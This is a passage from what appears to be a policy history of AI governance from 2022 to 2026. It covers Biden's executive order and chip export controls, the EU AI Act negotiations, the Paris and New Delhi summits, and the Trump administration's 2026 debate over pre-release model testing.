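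Wang and colleagues later checked whether the companies had kept their promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company limits its employees' access to model weights, and looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with good security may have reasons not to describe it, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. But the White House had created no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders could judge only by what the companies published.

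### How aides described Biden's view of the danger

Zients said Biden told his staff that they could not move "at a normal government pace". Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order* that Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and that young Americans were suffering as a result. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that three seconds of recorded speech were enough to clone a voice. He worried about scammers calling older people, and he made labelling AI-generated material a priority.

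In these accounts, the idea of a machine escaping human control comes up only through a film. One weekend at Camp David, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about". Journalists have often repeated the story, but Reed did not say that the film changed any decision, and Biden had already spent months discussing AI with scientists, executives and campaigners. Aides told these stories as Biden was about to sign his order, when they had reason to present him as attentive. Barack Obama also helped draft the order, according to aides who spoke to Landers and Barr (2023) for *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*.

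### The duty to report large models

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such a threat are making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The third example brought a concern of safety researchers into a US executive order.

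Since officials cannot easily tell in advance which models will have such abilities, the order used computing power as a temporary test. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications), as well as any plans to train one. For models trained mainly on biological data such as gene sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule mainly affected the next generation of models.

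Owners had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26-operation threshold for reporting a model in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs use perhaps 40 percent of a cluster's theoretical speed, so they would take about a month. The government would therefore know about the clusters that could train a reportable model in a reasonable time, as well as the models themselves.

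The reports had to describe planned and current training, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, attempts to influence real events, and self-replication. But the order set no standard for models to meet and did not let officials stop a release.

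The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law passed during the Korean War. It gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information, so Biden could require companies to report without waiting for Congress. Fortune (2023) contrasted this duty with the July promises, which had no legal force. The Commerce Department began demanding information under the act in early 2024. That September it proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it did not finish the regulation before Biden left office.

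### Who gained from the order, and who objected

Safety researchers gained the most from the reporting duty, along with government work on testing methods and an American counterpart to Britain's AI safety institute. Civil rights groups and labour unions, which Boak and O'Brien said had put significant pressure on the White House, obtained long passages on discrimination, workplace surveillance and collective bargaining. Those passages mostly instructed federal agencies, so their effect on employers and landlords depended on what the agencies did next. The order could only encourage independent regulators to act, because they do not answer to the president in the same way.

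The companies avoided licensing and limits on training. The order also promised to attract foreign AI specialists and let them stay, which the companies badly wanted. The 111-page order offered something to almost everybody. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), reported immediate support from both the technology industry and its critics, but suspected the White House of trying "to paper over the growing tension" between rival AI factions. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, complained in its *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023) of "a huge gap between goals and reality".

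The most determined opposition came from investors and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. In November 2023, partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, several company founders and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote to Biden that the order could restrict open-source AI. They argued that open models are safer because many people can examine them, and that heavy reporting requirements would favor large companies over small ones.

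The duty would not have affected small companies for some time, because it applied only at 10^26 operations. The critics had more reason to worry about later changes, since the Commerce Department could change the threshold and the definition began at only "tens of billions" of parameters. Asking how a developer protects its weights also makes little sense if the developer publishes them. The administration partly met this objection in July 2024, when a Commerce Department report commissioned under the order recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them. This did not win back the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who announced their support for Donald Trump that same month. The Republican platform promised to repeal the order.

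### The chip controls of October 2022

Biden's strongest measure came on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to China, goods destined for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment used to make advanced chips there. Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories, which officials would normally refuse if a Chinese company owned the factory.

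Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning three weeks earlier in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said Washington had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. The Commerce Department justified the controls by what the Chinese state might do with AI in weapons programmes, faster military decision-making and surveillance of its own citizens, rather than by the risk of AI escaping human control.

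Ben Buchanan, who worked on the controls and later became Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a fuller account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide how fast AI improved. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and other researchers, then at OpenAI, had helped persuade him by showing that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. But the officials cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking when they argued for the controls, and Buchanan maintains that the policy does not "need AGI assumptions". That may have made it easier to get the policy past officials sceptical about AI. Buchanan is defending his own work, but his account fits the published reasons for the controls.

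### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

The United States needed help from the Netherlands and Japan for its controls on chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, and Japan's Tokyo Electron and Nikon also sell equipment that Chinese factories need. The Commerce Department said in October 2022 that it had "briefed and consulted" close allies, but the Dutch and Japanese governments had not yet adopted matching rules.

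Washington could have tried to compel Japan and the Netherlands. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, and the October controls already applied the rule to chips. Buchanan described using the same rule to ban chip-making equipment as the more aggressive option, and the administration chose to negotiate instead. Biden received the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023. Newspapers reported an agreement at the end of that month, but the governments did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's more advanced machines in September.

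Neither country's rules named China. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had said that her government would make its own assessment instead of copying the American measures. Rules that covered a technology rather than a country were easier to defend at home and in Beijing, which widened what Putnam calls the win-set. The possibility that Washington would impose the controls anyway probably widened it further, though this is an inference.

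Chinese factories used the time taken by negotiations to buy chip-making equipment. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, cited a chart showing that exports of this equipment had doubled after the controls began. Nvidia meanwhile designed chips for China that fell just below the American limits, until the Commerce Department tightened those limits in October 2023. Buchanan said he would have acted faster and more aggressively, but that Sullivan had to balance concerns that a technical adviser did not.

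### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the controls to most of the world. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions. In practice, the exceptions divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy the chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. About 120 others, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, faced caps on their purchases.

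The Commerce Department's caps allowed each middle-tier country 790 million units of processing performance through 2027. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training AI, counts for about 15,800 units, so the cap equalled roughly 50,000 H100s. Elon Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 in one data centre in Memphis. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most capable models, which it identified by the safety order's threshold of 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights.

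Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, objected that officials had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret and that the rule would weaken America's position by pushing customers towards foreign suppliers. Allies objected to how the rule ranked them. It put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, even though they share a single market with the other ten. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that European purchases of American chips were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

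The administration replied that chips sold to poorly guarded data centres could end up serving China, and that the caps would affect few buyers. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. Companies that met security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, and governments that signed security agreements could double their country's cap. This was a reasonable answer for universities and small firms, but it did not address why Poland, a NATO ally, ranked below Ireland, which is not in NATO.

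The diffusion rule used both ways of calling AI a threat. Its controls on chips going through third countries were about China. The administration's case for guarding model weights also included the danger that anyone holding them, not only China, might get help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The safety order had also mixed the two. It told the Commerce Department to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, citing malicious hacking from abroad. Fear of losing control of AI shaped the order's definition of a dual-use model and its tests for self-replication, but it was not needed to justify the chip controls.

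Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defence of the chip controls was that "it buys us time". He meant time to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies before China did, not to test it. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, he said the administration had been building a foundation for a technology that would arrive under its successors.

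### What survived under Trump

Biden's successors undid much of this groundwork. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report large models. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

The Commerce Department had given exporters 120 days to comply with the diffusion rule, so the decision to enforce it fell to Trump. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the department began withdrawing the rule and told its enforcement officers to ignore it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The department said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of governments by treating them as second-class, which closely followed the objections of Nvidia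 and the middle-tier countries. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, where Nvidia announced a large sale of chips. In The Ringer's *American Democracy As We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, described the new thinking as a Silicon Valley view that America should build "global ecosystems" around its chips.

The 2022 controls on China outlasted Biden, though Trump later changed which chips Nvidia could sell there. They rested on a 2018 statute and regulations already in force, and both parties supported them. The Dutch and Japanese controls were in those countries' own law, so no American president could repeal them. The American safety institute continued under a new name, CAISI. Trump did not cancel the July 2023 promises either, and their text commits the companies until regulation on the same subjects takes effect,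 which could take a long time. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that his June 2026 order sets up another voluntary framework and that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of AI models.

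## France and India: Emmanuel Macron, Narendra Modi and the turn from safety to industry

France signed the Bletchley Declaration in early November 2023. Eight days later, French officials helped stall a European law that would have put binding duties on the developers of powerful AI models. President Emmanuel Macron wanted France to have its own AI industry, and three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded a promising company, Mistral, in Paris that spring. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had a similar ambition for his country of 1.4 billion people. Neither leader denied that AI could be dangerous, but when they hosted summits after Bletchley, they gave most of the attention to investment, jobs and access.

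### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the draft regulated AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would have to meet strict requirements. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Parliament then had to negotiate with the national governments, and at a technical meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy led the opposition to any such duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The law firm attributes the three governments' "sudden U-turn" to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

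As an alternative, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct in a joint paper, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Companies would publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Companies would also get some leeway on sanctions. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the paper argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself.

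Safety researchers disagreed with that argument more than with any detail of the code. The law can hold a hospital or bank responsible for dangers that come from how it uses a system. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, or that can resist correction, is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it, and its developer is best placed to find the danger. Regulating only the uses would also have moved costs from Mistral to its customers, many of them small firms that could not test a model they had not built.

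Cédric O, Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was now an advocate for Mistral, as well as an adviser to the company and a shareholder. In June 2023 he had helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's draft of the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. That September the French government appointed O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to its new commission on AI. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the act, said that Mistral was defending its own interests rather than the public's. What O told Macron, if anything, is not public. Macron had promoted French AI since 2017, so he may not have needed persuading.

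A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to object to the joint paper. Critics pointed out that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed a code of conduct, and that they would face no penalty for breaking it. Industry associations wrote in support of the three governments.

Negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December by splitting the models into two groups. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that carry "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.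 A developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

The European threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's safety order, low enough to include GPT-4. Mistral's models at the time probably fell below it, so the company had in effect won an exemption. It would lose that exemption once it built a model as large as GPT-4, which it had said it aimed to do.

The law's preamble lists systemic risks that developers should consider, including weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the largest models must assess. Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused. A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.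 Safety researchers' concerns thus gained more legal force in Europe than in Britain or the United States, even though France had tried to prevent this.

Macron was still unhappy with the compromise. Three days after the deal, he complained in Toulouse that Europe was regulating faster and harder than its competitors and could end up regulating things it no longer invented. He did not argue that the risks were imaginary. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard for months that strict rules would hand the market to American companies.

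### From Seoul to Paris

The second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, kept safety as its main subject. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, promised to publish frameworks describing the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. There was no penalty for breaking the promise, but the frameworks were due by the next summit, in France. Many of the companies had published one by then. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that none of them presented its framework there and that they showed new products instead.

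Macron changed the summit's title from "AI Safety" to "AI Action". More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley. CSIS points out that the size made consensus harder but suited a host looking for investors. In the French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Macron called the future of AI a political issue, "one of sovereignty and strategic independence". His special envoy, Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the commission on which O and Mensch sat, promised "a shift from science fiction to reality". She was writing about demystifying AI for the public, but anyone who feared losing control of AI could reasonably have taken the phrase as a dismissal.

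The organisers divided the agenda into five tracks: work, public interest AI, global governance, culture and innovation, and trust. Safety came under trust, along with disinformation and discrimination. The plans for that track mention "serious risks that could result from malicious use" but not systems that escape human control, though the organisers promised in the press kit that no subject would be avoided.

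The evening before the summit opened, Macron announced on television that investors had promised €109 billion for AI in France, which was the summit's biggest result. *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, a critical French newsletter article by cafetech, described the figure as an answer to Stargate, the American data-centre project that Trump had announced at the White House a month earlier. Most of the money was for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates was to supply between €30 billion and €50 billion of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). These were promises rather than spending, but they came to more than 40 times the roughly €2.5 billion that the French state had spent on its AI strategy since 2018. Private investors could offer or withhold far more money than safety researchers could.

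Macron told the summit that France would build data centres as fast as it had rebuilt Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. Hallam (2025), in *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*, connected this promise to the fear that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Macron also promoted a real advantage, France's plentiful nuclear electricity, and answered Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He said that Europe should bring its rules back into line with the rest of the world.

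The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out shortly before the summit, but the leaders built little of their agenda on it. The scientific part of the programme was a conference on 6 and 7 February, before the leaders arrived. Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, spent the following days at side events, some of them about loss of control. CSIS describes what amounted to two summits, one for industry and investors and a "very lively" one for nearly everyone else.

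Modi, the co-chair, addressed the largest fear directly but briefly. In his opening address, he said that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that "no one holds the key to our collective future" except humans (PMIndia, 2025). Safety researchers would agree that humans control their future now, but they worry that humans may lose that control. Modi did not say what would prevent this.

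### Vance's speech and the missing signatures

JD Vance, the American vice president, was much blunter. He told the leaders, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", and not about AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The Spectator's *Read* highlighted his line that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Vance made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, too much regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it would create jobs for American workers. He added that restrictions would help established companies against newcomers.

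Vance aimed much of the speech at his hosts. He complained about the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher writing in UnHerd, read the speech as an attempt to balance technology donors who wanted deregulation against voters who feared for their jobs. In Putnam's terms, Vance was also addressing the domestic side of the negotiation. CSIS observes that he and Macron agreed on playing down risks and promoting investment. They disagreed about whose companies should benefit. Macron answered that AI needed "rules" and a "framework of trust", according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*.

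About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed the final statement. It called for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (quoted in DW, 2025) and sustainable for people and the planet. It praised the two earlier summits and noted the promises companies had made there. CSIS slightly exaggerates in suggesting that safety had disappeared from the official documents, but the statement contains no warning like Bletchley's of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its practical measures were a platform for public interest AI, a network to study effects on jobs, and more work on AI's energy use, none of which restricts what a developer may build.

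The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The American government gave no immediate explanation, but CSIS reports that it disliked the emphasis on international institutions and the references to inclusion, diversity and the environment. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on national security. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The official British objection resembled that of the safety researchers. But Britain was also seeking good relations with the new American administration, and the timing made some observers doubt that the wording was its only reason.

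The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, urged countries not to sign, because it found the statement vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". He ran one of the companies a stronger agreement would have restricted, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as a campaigner's complaint. Krishnamurthy (2025) also reported in *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration* that the summit had sidelined discussion of risks.

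### Europe delays its own rules

In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Mensch and the heads of Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Large American technology companies also wanted a delay, and the Trump administration was pressing Brussels over its digital rules in general. The Commission first replied that there would be no pause. On 18 November, France and Germany jointly called for a 12-month postponement of the rules for high-risk uses. The next day, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) describes the package. The Commission had been preparing it for months, so the two governments were backing a change that was already planned.

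EU governments and the European Parliament reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics, education and critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* gives August 2028 as the new date for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. The law also bans apps that create sexual images of people without their consent.

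The official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* presents the delay as a way to ensure that they would be, and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that businesses were worried about the original date for this reason. This is a fair argument for a delay, but it is less convincing because the same companies had opposed so much of the law from the beginning.

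The delay did not apply to the duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which took effect in August 2025 even though the executives had asked for a pause on those too. Europe therefore postponed protections against unfair treatment in hiring and education while keeping its rules on catastrophic risk. Critics of Bletchley had complained that speculative dangers were crowding out present harms.

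### New Delhi, February 2026

Modi's summit focused on access from the start. He opened the leaders' meeting on 19 February 2026 by calling for AI to be "democratised", especially in the Global South, and for humans to be more than data points or raw material for AI. PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists his other priorities: jobs and retraining, national control over data, labels on AI-generated content, and AI that is safe for children.

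Modi also acknowledged the danger. He compared AI to nuclear power, which had proved both destructive and useful, and said that humans must stay in command. He said AI should be like satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. The comparison fits a chatbot that gives advice better than it fits an AI agent, which people use so that they do not have to approve each step.

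Modi then said that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and that India saw fortune. In the original text of the speech, in narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026), he adds in Hindi that people who see fear always talk that way. The official English summary leaves this out. Here Modi treats warnings about AI as a matter of temperament, which lets a leader avoid judging whether they are correct.

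Modi's most substantial claim about safety was that millions of young people can make AI better and safer if developers share their code. Some countries and companies, he said, want instead to develop it in secret as a strategic asset. Sharing code has worked well for ordinary software, where outsiders find faults and the owner fixes them. But anyone who downloads an open AI model's weights can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For a country without a frontier lab, however, open models may be the only advanced ones that nobody else can switch off.

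*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and the Adani Group $100 billion by 2035. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a data-centre business run by the Indian company TCS, and Anthropic, whose second-largest market is now India, announced an office in Bengaluru. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years, and NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China* (2026) reports that he claimed over $250 billion for infrastructure alone. The two largest pledges total $210 billion, but spread evenly over their terms they would bring only about $50 billion in the first two years.

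The frontier labs also voluntarily committed in New Delhi to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models, to help governments study the effect on jobs, and to test the models better in languages other than English. Both commitments are useful, and the second has some value for safety, since a model's safeguards may work less well in Hindi or Tamil. But neither adds to the promise some of the same companies had made at Seoul not to release a model that was too dangerous.

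The declaration does not mention severe risks. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety". Its one passage on the subject says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognises voluntary measures led by industry. The summit's working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". It is not known who asked for the change. Britain's institute had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name a year earlier.

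Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks up to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". None of this reached the official outcome, because diplomats had settled the wording before most participants arrived. A draft that EU governments received on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text almost word for word.

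When the declaration came out on 21 February, a day late, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the number at 91 three days later. The endorsers included China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. A large part of the reason so many endorsed it is probably that the wording committed them to nothing.

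### Access against control

Macron and Modi had a serious case for turning from safety to industry. According to the French press kit, seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none. Nolan says the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A government outside those two countries could reasonably conclude that a safety agreement among the leading countries would mostly protect their lead. It also had more immediate worries, such as whether its people would have jobs and whether a foreign company could cut off its hospitals' access to AI. In New Delhi, Mensch argued that every organisation that relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button".

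Some safety researchers shared that concern. Bengio told Nolan that countries without a trustworthy partner should be "preparing Plan B", because no single country should be able to use AI to dominate the rest. He saw independence and safety as compatible. Critics of the Paris and New Delhi summits objected that the hosts had treated the two as alternatives, and had diverted the only regular meeting at which American, Chinese and other leaders discussed AI's dangers together. Frontier models had become much more capable since Bletchley, while the official texts contained less and less about what could go wrong. If loss of control is a real possibility, a French or Indian system could escape its owners' control as easily as an American one, and each new national champion adds another competitor with a reason to hurry.

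The hosts could answer that the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul had not restricted anyone either. Those summits produced promises, and Europe's binding rules came from a legislature. Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, told Nolan that any commitments at all from New Delhi were "a good sign" and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

By the leaders' own standard, independence, the results were mixed. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant American technology with local systems built on top. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips. Much of the investment promised in France and India depended on foreign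 money or foreign chips, and by June 2026 Macron was demanding access to American models.

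## The United States in spring 2026: Trump's order on testing AI models before release

For its first fifteen months, Donald Trump's second administration treated most warnings about AI as an excuse for regulation. Then, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models before release. He had refused to sign a nearly identical text twelve days earlier.

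### A policy of winning the race

After signing the January 2025 order to review Biden's AI policy, Trump asked David Sacks, a venture investor and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, whether it would take America "to the forefront", according to The Information. "Absolutely," Sacks said. "We got to win." That July the administration published its AI Action Plan. In the introduction, Sacks, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national security adviser Marco Rubio wrote that the AI race "is America's to win", according to the copy posted by Chiang.

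Sacks called the people who warned about AI a "doomer industrial complex" and accused them of using fear to get the regulations they wanted, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American testing institute CAISI in June 2025 and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. But CAISI continued to test models, and the Action Plan gave it more to do.

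The administration also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. An attempt through Congress failed in 2025 after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, withdrew her support, according to NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. On 11 December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*. He also asked for a federal law to override them. Sacks left his White House post in late March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and could still reach Trump by phone.

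### The model that alarmed the banks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A criminal with the same model could have found them too. The company gave roughly 50 organisations access to let them repair their software first.

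That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury to warn them about the risks of Anthropic's new AI model, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then confirmed the meeting on television.

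The government was fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, which would have included autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when the company refused. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, nevertheless met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Both sides called the meeting productive in statements quoted in Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*. Trump's staff may have begun to make a new AI policy without him, since he said "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about the meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

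By then officials were already informally controlling access to Anthropic's model Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and hacks foreign networks, was testing it, according to people who spoke to Defense One (2026). When Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not get the same scrutiny, although Britain's AI Security Institute had found it almost as capable as Mythos.

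### "Just like an FDA drug"

In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that people at the leading companies said they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures.

Hassett then went further than his colleagues wanted, saying on 6 May that models which might create vulnerabilities should be "released to the wild after they have been proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe and works, so the comparison implied that developers would need a licence to release such models. Wiles responded in a rare post on X that Trump was "not in the business of picking winners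 and losers" and that his government would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" (Mitchell, 2026, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*). Hassett soon said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (Axios, 2026, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*).

Anonymous officials described three camps to Politico, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. Sacks wanted as little government involvement as possible. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to show their models to the government voluntarily. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and his deputy for research, Emil Michael, wanted stronger measures because they feared that rivals such as China would obtain or exploit the models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was trying to write something all of them could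 accept. The third camp may have been less active than this suggests. Sources for WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* said that the Pentagon had a secondary role in drafting the order and that Michael mainly wanted early access to the models.

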